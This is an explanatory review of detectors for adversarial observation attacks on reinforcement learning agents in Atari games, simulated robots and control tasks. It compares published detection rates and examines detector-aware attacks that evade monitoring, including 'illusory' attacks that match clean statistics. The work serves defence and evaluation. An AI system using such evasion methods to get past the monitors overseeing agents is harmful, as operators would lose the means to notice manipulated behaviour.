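Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues introduced the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³) in 2021 and revised the paper in 2022. Wu and colleagues still list it among detection methods in their 2025 survey. It relies on what the paper calls temporal coherence: in normal play, the probability of each action given the previous one is about the same in every episode. The detector works as follows:

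1. Run the agent for k₁ clean episodes and count how often each action follows each other action. This gives a table of conditional probabilities.
2. Run it for k₂ more clean episodes. At each step, compute the same table for the episode so far and its divergence from the learned table. Set the threshold at the p-th percentile of these divergences.
3. In operation, start a new table for each episode and ignore the first t₁ steps, when the divergence is high even without an attack.
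4. Raise an alarm if the divergence is above the threshold for a share r of a window of t₂ steps.

The paper's wording of the last condition is ambiguous, but its values of r, from 0.6 to 1.0, make most sense as a share of the window. Tekgul and colleagues also tried sequences of other lengths, but pairs worked best.

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), where p is a learned probability and q the matching one in the current episode. Suppose the agent repeats its last action 90% of the time in clean play and 60% of the time under attack. The divergence is then

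0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31.

In a clean episode where the agent repeats its action 88% of the time, the divergence is only about 0.002, so a detection threshold can be set well above that.

Tekgul and colleagues used 12 episodes for the table and 24 for the threshold in every game. They chose the other settings separately for each game and agent:

| Game | Agent | Percentile p | Share r | Skipped steps t₁ | Window t₂ | Delay at 15 decisions a second |
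|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN, A2C, PPO | 100 | 0.9 | 400 | 200 | 40 s |
| Freeway | DQN | 95 | 0.8 | 400 | 200 | 40 s |
| Freeway | A2C | 100 | 1.0 | 400 | 200 | 40 s |
| Freeway | PPO | 90 | 0.9 | 200 | 200 | 27 s |
| Breakout | DQN | 97 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 7 s |
| Breakout | A2C | 100 | 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 7 s |
| Breakout | PPO | 97 | 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 7 s |

The delay in the last column is the time it takes to skip the first steps and fill one window. In Pong, that is 400 + 200 = 600 decisions, or 40 seconds. A controller that makes one decision a minute would take ten hours to make 600 decisions.

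The tests covered five attacks on three agents per game, with ε = 0.01. In Pong, AD³ had perfect precision and recall in all 15 combinations. In Freeway it was perfect in 12 of 15. In the other three, it missed two in ten episodes of FGSM against the DQN agent, and four or five in ten for each of two attacks against the PPO agent. Tekgul and colleagues say it missed them because these attacks changed few actions, as few as 20–30% in some episodes. At least one of the attacks on the PPO agent left its score high, so missing it did little harm. But FGSM cut the DQN agent's average score from 34 to 0, so an attack can be hard to detect this way and still ruin the agent's performance.

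Results in Breakout depended heavily on the agent. For A2C, detection was perfect except for a recall of 0.8 against one attack. For DQN, precision was 0.7 against four attacks, and both precision and recall were 0.2 against the fifth. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall means that the detector flagged about 43% of clean episodes. In their conference slides, Tekgul and colleagues say the detector was not effective in Breakout and mention high false positive rates for the DQN and PPO agents.

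An attacked Breakout game can end after 112 steps, so the detector has to flag an attack before the probabilities in its table have stabilised. Breakout has four actions, which makes 16 pairs and 12 probabilities that can vary freely. By a standard approximation, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 12/(2n) after n steps, which is 0.1 after 60 steps and 0.015 after 400. A threshold high enough to allow for the early variation would miss weaker attacks, and a lower one would cause false alarms.

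Even the perfect scores come from only ten episodes each. If none of ten clean episodes raises an alarm, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Tuning the settings on attacked episodes probably also inflated the scores somewhat.

### Why rare attacks escape

AD³ builds its table from the whole episode, so clean steps dilute attacked ones. If the attacker in the example is active for a quarter of the episode, the agent repeats its action 82.5% of the time overall, and the divergence falls from 0.31 to 0.026. If the attacker is active for a tenth, the divergence is 0.005. The divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the attacked share, so it soon becomes as small as normal variation. An attack that starts late is diluted too, and after 1,000 clean decisions and 200 attacked ones, the divergence is only about 0.012.

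Tekgul and colleagues designed AD³ for attacks that last throughout the episode. They note that an attacker could escape it by attacking less often, but would then do less damage. They also exclude targeted attacks, which lure the agent into a particular state and may need to alter only a few observations. Such an attack could send a car to the wrong place with a single wrong turn, which would be hard to detect because one unusual pair of actions barely changes the table.

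Attacking less often does not always reduce the damage by much. Sun and colleagues tested their diffusion-based attack on a quarter of all steps. An undefended DQN agent's score fell from 680 to 50 or 0 in BankHeist and from 13,500 to 160 or 0 in RoadRunner, depending on the version of the attack. This attack alters frames much more than a faint perturbation does. An agent that plays this badly may also act unusually on the steps between attacks, which would make detection easier than the lower attack rate alone suggests.

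Other averaging detectors have the same weakness, though it can be milder. The detector in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses the agent's own value estimates. For each pair of state s and action a, it averages the error

d = Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′),

where Q is the estimated return from taking a in s, r is the reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. In a clean run, this average settles within (1 + γ)e of zero, where e is the largest error in the agent's estimates. The attacker in this paper replaces the state signal with a simulation learned from watching the system. Since the simulation is imperfect, it shifts the average by at least some amount Φ. If the attacker is active for a share ν of the time, the shift is νΦ, and the paper guarantees detection without false alarms in the long run only if

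νΦ > 2(1 + γ)e.

With γ = 0.4, e = 0.1 and Φ = 1, the attacker would have to be active more than 28% of the time. The signal here shrinks in proportion to that share, not with its square. A better-trained agent can detect rarer attacks because e is smaller. But the proof requires many visits to each state-action pair, which is unrealistic for images. The experiments used a random walk over 11 positions.

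### Taking the situation into account

AD³'s table does not record the situation in which the agent acted, so if an attacked Pong agent moves up when it should move down, but changes direction as often as usual, the table looks normal. A detector could avoid this by comparing each action with what the agent would normally do in that situation, but it would need a view of the situation that the attacker has not altered. In a team of agents, the teammates may have one.

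In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kazari, Shereen and Dán trained recurrent networks to predict an agent's next action from a teammate's observations. Each action's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its predicted probability and that of the most likely action. If the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the most likely action scores 0 and the least likely scores ln(0.1/0.7), or about −1.95. The detector averages these scores over a window of time and raises an alarm when the average is low.

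The AUROC for detecting an attack on one agent's observations was 0.999 in two scenarios of the battle game StarCraft II, 0.960 in a chase game and 0.873 in a food-gathering game. In the larger StarCraft scenario, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to zero. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the episode, detection took about 20 steps or fewer. Detection was slower in the chase game, relative to its 25-step episodes, because the agents' first moves are close to random and therefore hard to predict. Shortening the window delayed alarms, because it made the average noisier and so required a stricter threshold.

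A table of action pairs also needs a short list of actions, so AD³ does not apply directly to robots with continuous joint forces. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) replaced the list of probabilities with a bell-shaped distribution over continuous actions. It also replaced the windowed average with a running sum that resets to zero during normal behaviour, so a long clean period does not hide a later attack. The AUROC was at least 0.993 against the most harmful attack in each of four environments. These attacks changed the agent's actions directly, so the results are only indirect evidence about observation attacks.

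The 2025 paper concludes that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but some of its results are less reassuring. In one environment, making a single agent act at random cut the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4. This was two-thirds of the damage done by the worst attack, yet the detector's AUROC was only 0.68.

### Clustering transitions

When an agent has no teammates to watch it, a detector can check whether the environment responds to the agent's actions as usual. *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) does this with transitions. Each transition τ consists of an observation, the action taken, the next observation and the reward.

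They illustrate the idea with a maze of 3 × 3 squares. The agent moves up from the bottom row to the middle one, but the attacker reports that it is in the top row. The agent could normally be in the top row, so a detector that checks single observations finds nothing wrong. However, the reported move from the bottom row to the top is impossible, because the agent can move only one square at a time.

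To build the detector, Majadas and colleagues recorded about 25,000 clean transitions in each environment and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that each transition lies close to one of them. The radius of a cluster is the average distance of its members from the centre. In operation, the detector measures the distance from each new transition to the nearest centre,

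d(τ, c) = √Σₖ (τₖ − cₖ)²,

and raises an alarm if it exceeds that cluster's radius. This reduces a list of up to 14 numbers to a single distance, and needs no model of the environment.

The tests used a 10 × 10 grid and three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car) and swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot). The agents read between 2 and 6 numbers. One attack altered every observation, while two others waited for states with a high estimated value or a clear best action. The fourth used a policy trained to balance damage against the cost of attacking, in two versions. The paper reports these accuracies in detecting attacks with 1,024 clusters:

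| Environment | Every step | High-value states | Clear best action | Trained attack, damage first | Trained attack, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cartpole | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Mountain Car | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Acrobot | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The paper reports no false positive rate with these figures, which is a serious gap given how it sets the threshold. If the radius is the average distance, many clean transitions must lie outside it, about half if the distances are spread evenly around their average. The grid is an exception because it has so few distinct transitions that each gets its own cluster. The radius is then zero, and any transition missing from the clean data raises an alarm.

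AUROC is more informative here because it does not depend on the chosen radius. With 1,024 clusters, it was above 0.8 in the grid and Cartpole. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, it was also above 0.8 for the attack on high-value states, but lower for the attacks on every step and on states with a clear best action. Using more clusters generally improved detection.

Majadas and colleagues attribute the poor results in Mountain Car to small changes that hardly alter the car's path. The distance formula may also contribute, because it adds up differences in raw units. The car's velocity never exceeds 0.07, while its position spans 1.8 and its actions have the values 0, 1 and 2. Falsifying the velocity by 0.025, more than a third of its maximum, therefore adds very little to the distance. Scaling each input by its normal variation would improve the formula for controllers that read inputs in different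 units.

Some false alarms occurred after the trained attack had pushed the agent into unfamiliar states and stopped. The detector flagged the genuine transitions that followed. Majadas and colleagues count these alarms as errors and suggest recording more exploratory behaviour in the clean runs. But an alarm at that point is useful to an operator, because the attack has left the agent off course.

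### What the defender can still do

The clustering detector checks each transition as soon as the next observation and the reward arrive. Like Visual Foresight, it can therefore raise an alarm before the agent acts on that observation. The defender can then replace the observation, choose a safe default action or hand control to another system. Majadas and colleagues consider detectors that only compare whole episodes useless against attackers, because the damage may be done by the time the detectors respond.

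A late alarm can still be useful in a long-running task, because the operator can switch to a backup controller or inspect the link that carries the observations to stop the attack from continuing. Tekgul and colleagues also suggest using the alarm afterwards to find out where and why the system failed. In a team, Kazari and colleagues' detectors identify which agent is behaving abnormally, so the others can exclude it or adjust to it.

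The value of an early alarm also depends on the response to it. Tekgul and colleagues ran Visual Foresight on their DQN agent for Pong with ε = 0.01. The agent kept its perfect score of 21 under FGSM, but scored only 0.7 and 0.4 under two universal perturbations, and −19.7 and −21 under two attacks that reuse averaged gradients. AD³ detected all five attacks, but it cannot correct the agent's actions.

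False alarms also limit the use of per-step detectors. Majadas and colleagues' procedure stops the agent at the first alarm. For 95% of clean 300-step Cartpole episodes to finish, the false positive rate could be at most about 1 in 5,800 steps, assuming independent errors. A defender could relax this requirement by responding mildly to a per-step alarm, such as by acting on a predicted observation, and interrupting the task only after an alarm based on a longer period.

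## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from attackers who ignored the detector. Such a rate measures how one attack scores when the attacker doesn't try to lower the score. An attacker who knows the detector can look for a perturbation that misleads the agent and also scores like a clean observation. The defender needs to know whether such perturbations exist, and can't find this out by testing against an attacker who is unaware of the detector.

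The odds-ratio test caught between 26% and 91% of ordinary FGSM perturbations. But when Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen ran it in six Atari games against an attack that had already broken it on image classifiers, it caught between 0.6% and 1.6%, about what random alarms would catch at the test's 1% false positive rate.

### What a fair test requires

That attack came from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramer, Carlini and colleagues set out a method for testing defences against informed attackers. As Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen summarise it, the attack should be as simple as possible while still targeting the detector accurately, and the attacker should optimise a quantity that corresponds closely to defeating the whole defence. Otherwise the attack may fail even against a weak detector.

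An attacker who knows the detector can still ignore it, so a detector-aware attack that does less harm than an unaware one is not the best attack available. A fair test includes several attacks and reports the one that is worst for the defender. It also keeps the false positive rate fixed and reports the harm alongside the detection rate, because an attacker can avoid detection by doing nothing.

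An attack that breaks one detector can be a weak test of another. The curvature test caught 86% to 99% of the perturbations from the attack that defeated the odds-ratio test. In Seaquest, Boxing and Robotank, it caught a larger share of these than of perturbations from the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack. If Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen had stopped testing there, their detector would have looked almost immune to informed attackers.

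### The curvature test

They went on to design an attack specifically for the curvature test and searched widely for its best settings. They considered only settings that cost the attack at most 10% of its effect on the agent's performance. The table compares the share of perturbations caught with the share for Carlini and Wagner's unaware attack, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Game | Second-order test, unaware | Second-order test, aware | First-order test, unaware | First-order test, aware |
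|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 91.0% | 65.0% | 69.5% | 34.6% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 34.8% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% | 64.2% | 35.1% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% | 51.6% | 19.3% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% | 78.5% | 62.1% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% | 49.4% | 32.5% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% | 11.9% | 9.7% |

The second-order test's average detection rate fell from 86% against the unaware attacker to 63% against the informed one. The drop varied greatly between games. Against the unaware attacker, the test had similar detection rates in RoadRunner and Alien, so a defender could not have predicted from those results that it would catch 85% of the informed attacker's perturbations in RoadRunner but only 45% in Alien.

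How serious these rates are depends on how the alarms are used. In Seaquest, where the detection rate was lowest, the test raised an alarm on 38% of attacked steps, compared with 1% of clean ones. If the alarms were independent, the chance of ten attacked steps in a row without one would be less than 1%, so an operator who tracked the alarm rate would soon notice a sustained attack. But an agent that relies on the detector to replace each false observation would still act on 62% of them.

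The informed attacker also had far more computing time than a running game allows. The attack used up to 30,000 iterations per observation, but an Atari agent that acts 15 times a second would leave about two microseconds for each iteration. Testing against such an attacker is reasonable because faster methods may follow, but the results in the table probably overstate what an attacker could do today against a live agent.

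### Detection and denoising

To defeat Xiong and colleagues' defence for simulated robots, an attacker has to deal with the detector, the denoiser and the policy. Xiong and colleagues adapted their four attacks to target all three jointly. The table shows how the agent's reward changes under each of these aware attacks compared with the unaware version. The last two columns give the lowest reward under any of the four attacks, and the aware figures there are calculated from the rounded percentages.

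| Robot | Algorithm | Largest change of action | Lowest estimated value | Trained attacker | Planner | Lowest reward, unaware | Lowest reward, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3 | +63% | +6% | +17% | +4% | 2,219 | 3,290 |
| Hopper | PPO | −16% | −18% | −12% | −11% | 2,615 | 2,200 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | +19% | +10% | 0% | +5% | 4,005 | 4,760 |
| Walker2d | PPO | +12% | −18% | −16% | +17% | 1,393 | 1,170 |
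| HalfCheetah | TD3 | −14% | +6% | +8% | +3% | 8,174 | 7,690 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | −23% | +10% | +17% | +20% | 3,765 | 4,410 |
| Ant | TD3 | −28% | −17% | −14% | −18% | 2,137 | 1,770 |
| Ant | PPO | −24% | +40% | +11% | −22% | 1,042 | 1,460 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | +9% | +28% | −3% | −6% | 4,042 | 4,820 |
| Humanoid | PPO | +28% | +23% | +1% | +6% | 1,695 | 1,800 |

The reward fell in 16 of the 40 cases, by at most 28%, and rose in 23. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the difficulty of the task, because the attacker has to mislead both the policy and the detector, and both added networks behave partly at random. That may be true of the attacks they ran, but the increases also show that stronger attacks were available. In this experiment an alarm affects the attacker only through the reward, so an informed attacker would have gone back to the unaware attack whenever it did more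 harm. On that basis, knowing about the defence lowered the worst-case reward in only four of the ten cases, by 6% to 17%.

The result calls for caution for other reasons too. The paper's main text describes an attacker who tries to lower the detector's error, but the formulas in its appendix reward the attacker for raising it. If the experiments followed the appendix, the attack might have made alarms more likely. The paper also gives no detection rates for this test, so it is unclear whether the attacks got past the detector. Randomness does not reliably stop an informed attacker either. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's first-order test also uses random noise, but their informed attack accounted for the noise and lowered the test's detection rate in every game.

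### A limit in principle

Better attacks might lower these detection rates further, and better detectors might raise them again. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) examines the limits of detection. A detector must decide from the agent's observations and actions alone whether they could have come from the clean environment. If false observations have exactly the same statistics as clean ones, no detector can tell them apart.

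Let P be the distribution of sequences in clean operation and Q the distribution under attack. Let α be the false positive rate and β the share of attacks missed, so that the true positive rate is 1 − β. Every possible detector then satisfies

α ln(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / β) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P and Q are the same, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too, which happens only when 1 − β = α. The detector then raises alarms equally often on clean and attacked sequences.

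The formula also limits detection when the distributions differ slightly. At a false positive rate of 1%, a divergence of 0.1 allows a true positive rate of at most about 13%, and a divergence of 1 allows about 65%. The divergence adds up over the steps of the sequence, so a defender can improve detection by watching for longer. If every step contributes 0.001, the total reaches 1 after a thousand steps. An attacker can evade a defender who watches indefinitely only if the divergence is exactly zero.

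Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the limit with a system that starts in one of two states, the first a third of the time and the second two-thirds. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0. But the first state then seems to occur two-thirds of the time, and a defender who counts the states will notice. An attacker whose false reports preserve the original frequencies is undetectable, but reduces the expected reward only to 1/6.

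In an earlier version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues divide detection into a series of checks. The defender checks whether the environment can produce each observation, whether the observation follows from the previous observation and action with the right probability, and whether earlier history influences it when it should not. Detectors that examine a single image address the first check, and those that predict the next observation or examine transitions address the second. The third can require very many observations. A sequence that passes every check may still be false, because the checks cover only what the agent sees.

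The limit does not make every system vulnerable, since the earlier version proves that in some environments no perfectly undetectable attack exists. The experiments also assume that the attacker knows how the clean environment responds to each action, and that the agent gets no trustworthy reward signal during operation. A sensor that the attacker cannot alter can help. In CartPole, Franzmeyer and colleagues left either the cart's or the pole's readings untouched. Agents trained under attack learned to use the untouched readings, and the pole's readings were more useful than the cart's.

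### Tests on detectors and people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two kinds of attack that take detection into account. One limits the divergence to suit the detector's sensitivity, and the other is undetectable in theory. The detector learns the environment's dynamics from clean runs and accumulates evidence over an episode. Its threshold flags about 3% of clean episodes. The table gives the agent's average reward, followed by the share of episodes flagged. The standard and limited-divergence attacks share a perturbation bound of 0.2 on scaled observations, while the undetectable attack has no such bound.

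| Environment | No attack | Standard attack | Limited divergence | Undetectable in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged nearly every episode under the standard attack, which ignores the detector, but it flagged the two attacks that account for it about as often as clean operation or less. Detection was still the more promising defence against large perturbations, because robust training did little at this perturbation bound. Training against a learned attacker improved performance under attack by 8% on average, and adding random noise to the observations improved it by 15%.

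In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the 1,000 limited-divergence episodes but 3.1% of the 1,000 clean ones, a difference too large to be chance. The false observations were apparently more regular than real ones, so a detector that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might have caught some of them.

The paper's summary scores also overstate the benefit of detection. They count a flagged episode as harmless, which assumes the alarm came in time. Under the standard attack, the CartPole agent kept the pole up for about nine steps, so the detector would have had to raise the alarm and trigger a response within that time.

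Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate-level students to watch short videos of CartPole and Pendulum. The students, who were not told about attacks, first saw a clean example, then judged whether each new video showed the same system. They marked 34% of clean videos as different, compared with 81% and 83% of videos for two standard attacks and 32% for the limited-divergence attack. The difference between 34% and 32% was not statistically significant.

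The study had only ten participants, so its failure to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The clips were also very short, at 100 frames for Pendulum and 10 for CartPole. The students' false alarm rate of one in three suggests that they found even the clean videos hard to judge. An experienced operator who watched a familiar system for hours might do better.

### What avoiding detection costs the attacker

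Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that their detector's remaining strength comes from a fundamental trade-off. When they made perturbations harder to detect, fewer of them changed the agent's action. They link this to their proof about curvature, but the proof doesn't guarantee the result here, because an attacker who also tries to avoid the detector is solving a different problem from the one in the proof.

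The experiments support a trade-off between evading detection and harming the agent's performance, but its size varies. In the curvature tests, an attacker who gave up at most 10% of the attack's effect halved the detection rate in Alien and nearly halved it in Seaquest. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen do not report how far the rate would fall if the attacker gave up more. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, the limited-divergence attack kept about two-thirds of the standard attack's damage in Pendulum and HalfCheetah, 71% in Hopper and more than 99% in CartPole. The theoretically undetectable attack kept 96% in CartPole but only 16% in Hopper.

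Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their diffusion-based attack on image-based agents. As they made the attack more harmful, its false frames became less realistic. A detector can therefore reduce the damage even when it rarely raises an alarm, because the attacker has to weaken the attack to avoid detection. But the CartPole results show that the reduction can be negligible, so a defender would need to measure it for each system.

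### Does memory of past frames help?

Lin and colleagues argued in 2017 that their frame-prediction detector would be difficult for an informed attacker to fool because it relies on several past frames. They did not test this, and Tekgul and Marchal's re-test used attacks that did not account for the detector.

The closest test is in the earlier version of *Illusory Attacks*, where Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, and flagged an episode if any prediction was too far off. With a false positive rate of 3%, the detector caught standard attacks almost every time, but it rarely caught attacks that kept consecutive observations consistent. This is only indirect evidence about Lin and colleagues' method, because the observations were lists of at most 17 numbers, and the detector looked back only one step and compared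 observations instead of actions.

A longer memory should make an informed attacker's task harder by ruling out more false observations. It cannot overcome the limit in principle, because if the whole sequence has the right statistics, the earlier frames contain no evidence of an attack. Yang and Xu's restoration method, which uses past observations and actions, also did badly against Sun and colleagues' attack. It is still unknown how much memory helps against an informed attacker who can make only faint changes to a game's frames.

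### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Sun and colleagues reported that two detectors that compare consecutive frames flagged every standard attack with a bound of 15/255 in Freeway but missed both versions of the team's own attack. A third detector recognised at least 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated frames but at most 5% of the frames from the team's attack. In February 2026, He and colleagues found that two image detectors caught their new attack about half as often as they caught FGSM.

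The Freeway result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two detectors were not very sensitive. They also missed two of the three standard attacks with a bound of 1/255 and a one-degree rotation of the image. Sun and colleagues report only whether each attack was detected, with no false positive rate. But the standard attacks that escaped detection did less harm than the diffusion-based attack. An agent defended by DP-DQN scored 30 to 31 under them, at least 8 points higher than under the diffusion-based attack. These detection tests did not include the curvature test or Xiong and colleagues' detector, so it remains unclear how well either would detect attacks that change what a frame shows instead of adding faint noise.

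## Does a detector that works in one environment work in another?

Most studies of attack detectors report results for several games or robots, but the experimenters usually refitted the detector for each environment, and some also chose new settings. The results therefore mostly show that the same method works across environments, not that a detector fitted in one environment would work in another, as an operator might hope.

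### Three meanings of transfer

A claim that a detector transfers can mean any of the following:

- The method works after refitting. The defender collects clean runs in the new environment, trains any models from scratch and may choose new settings.
- The method works with the same settings. The defender still fits models and thresholds to new clean runs, but keeps choices such as the length of a time window or the target false positive rate.
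- The fitted detector works unchanged. The defender copies it, models and thresholds included, and needs no data from the new environment.

The difference between refitting and keeping the settings matters because good settings are hard to find without examples of attacks, which an operator rarely has. The table sorts the attack-detection studies by these claims:

| Study and detector | Environments | After refitting | With the same settings | Unchanged |
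|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, frame prediction | Five Atari games | Compared favourably with three image detectors | Unclear | No test |
| Tekgul and Marchal, re-test of frame prediction | Pong, Freeway | Mixed in Pong, better in Freeway | Same threshold in both games | No test |
| Tekgul and Marchal, pairs of actions (AD³) | Pong, Freeway, Breakout | Perfect in Pong, weakest in Breakout | No test: settings tuned for each game and agent | No test |
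| Xiong and colleagues, reconstruction | Five simulated robots | Higher reward under attack for all five | No test: attacked observations helped set the threshold | No test |
| Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, curvature | Seven Atari games | 69–100% of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Same procedure, refitted threshold | No test |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues, learned dynamics | Four control tasks | 96–100% of episodes under a standard attack flagged | Same target false positive rate, about 3% | No test |
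| Kazari and colleagues (2023), teammates' predictions | Four team games | AUROC 0.87 to 0.999 | Unclear | No test |
| Majadas and colleagues, clustering | A grid and three control tasks | Accuracy 0.61 to 1.00 | Same number of clusters | No test |
| He and colleagues, two image detectors | Three Atari games | 77–87% of FGSM attacks caught, false positive rate unknown | Unclear | No test |

There is fairly good evidence that detection methods work in a new environment after refitting, but most of it comes from transfers within one family of environments, from one Atari game to another or from one simulated robot to another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested their activation-distance method more widely, on Atari games, control tasks and driving scenarios.

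There is less evidence that a detector can keep its settings in a new environment. AD³'s Pong settings, for example, would fail in Breakout because they make the detector ignore the first 400 steps, and an attacked game can end after 112.

None of these studies ran a detector fitted in one environment, unchanged, in another. A limited literature search found no other study that had.

### The re-test of Visual Foresight

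The most informative independent check of an attack detector is Tekgul and Marchal's re-test of Visual Foresight, Lin and colleagues' frame-prediction method. They rebuilt it for their own DQN agents in Pong and Freeway. The prediction network used three past observations, and the alarm threshold was 0.01 in both games. The table gives the average score over ten episodes at ε = 0.01:

| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, Visual Foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, Visual Foresight |
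|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 | 34 | 32 |
| FGSM | −21 | 21 | 0 | 32.6 |
| Universal perturbation, different for each of the four stacked frames | −21 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| Universal perturbation, same for all four frames | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| Averaged gradients, computed during the episode | −20 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| Averaged gradients, computed in advance | −21 | −21 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

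In Pong, the defence restored the full score against FGSM. It recovered about half of the lost points under the two universal perturbations, bringing the score to just above zero, and barely helped against the two averaged-gradient attacks. In Freeway, it kept the score between 21 and 33 points under all five attacks. Someone who tested only FGSM would have concluded that the method transferred almost perfectly to the new agents.

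However, a Freeway agent can score about 21 by always moving forward. Robustly trained Freeway agents scored almost exactly this, between 20.9 and 21.1, under all five attacks at ε = 0.05. Visual Foresight's 20.9 in the last row may therefore come more from the agent moving forward than from recovering the true image. Its advantage also depended on the size of the perturbation. At ε = 0.02, its Freeway scores under the two averaged-gradient attacks dropped to 1.1 and 4.4.

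Tekgul and Marchal report scores for this test but no detection rates, so it is unclear whether the detector missed the attacks or the predicted frames were too poor to act on. They point out that the method depends on both the accuracy of its predictions and its threshold. Another possible reason, which nobody appears to have tested, is that FGSM computes a new perturbation at every step, while the other four attacks reuse one. A pattern that stays on the screen looks like part of the background, so a network that predicts the next frame from the last three may copy it into the prediction. The observed and predicted frames would then mislead the policy in the same way.

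Pong and Freeway were also among Lin and colleagues' original five games. The re-test kept the same environments but changed the agents, the attacks and the size of the perturbation, which was more than three times the original 0.003. A detector's performance can therefore collapse even when the game stays the same.

### Faults and changed conditions

Studies of out-of-distribution detection cover a wider range of environments. They test whether a detector flags inputs unlike those in training, whatever the cause. Most produce these inputs by introducing faults or altering the environment's physics.

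Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of measuring a policy's uncertainty. Two of them run the policy repeatedly with random units switched off (dropout) or random connections switched off (DropConnect). The third trains several copies of the policy, an ensemble, and measures how much they disagree. The test environments were Cartpole and Pendulum with altered masses, lengths, forces or gravity, and Pong with corrupted images. The table gives each method's best AUROC:

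| Environment | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Pendulum | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.619 |
| Pong | No test | 0.828 | 0.910 |

The ensemble came first in Cartpole and Pong but last in Pendulum. The learning algorithm may partly explain the difference, since the Pendulum agent learned with DDPG and the other two with DQN. The figures also overstate typical performance, because each is the method's best trial on the alteration that suited it best. For example, DropConnect's 0.992 was the highest of five trials in a version of Cartpole with eight times normal gravity, where its lowest was 0.693 and its average 0.824.

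Larger corruptions were not always easier to detect. When Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro shrank Pong's image to 30% of its size instead of 40% before enlarging it again, the coarser image lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 0.823 to 0.634. For random noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, eighteen times the bound at which attacks ruin a Pong agent's performance, the best AUROC was only 0.70.

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) tested seven environments with 4 to 28 inputs each. For each environment, they trained networks on 10,000 clean runs to predict the next observation, and used the prediction error as the anomaly score. They then introduced eight anomalies at random times. Four affected the sensors (noise, a dead sensor, a wrong scale and slow drift) and four affected the physics (wind from either side, altered gravity and altered body parts or motor power).

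Averaged over four prediction models, the AUROC in every environment was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults and between 0.77 and 0.83 for altered physics. The kind of anomaly therefore mattered more than the environment, which is good evidence that prediction error transfers after refitting. The results may be similar across environments partly because Danesh and Fern adjusted the anomalies to each environment so that the agent would not fail immediately.

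The alarms transferred less well. Danesh and Fern report a single alarm setting for the whole benchmark. With their best prediction model, it raised false alarms on 7% of clean steps in some tests and 17% in others. They consider rates of around 10% far too high for practical use and say they must fall by orders of magnitude.

### Noise that persists over time

The noise in these early benchmarks is usually independent from one step to the next. Real faults often persist. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, produces nearly the same error in every image. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, imitate this with noise that depends on its own past:

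Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is fresh random noise (not the perturbation bound) and φ sets how much of the last error remains. In a second version, the noise depends on its value two steps earlier. The agent learns with independent noise from the start, and at a random moment the noise becomes correlated without becoming stronger. The detector has to notice a change in the pattern, because there is no change in the amount.

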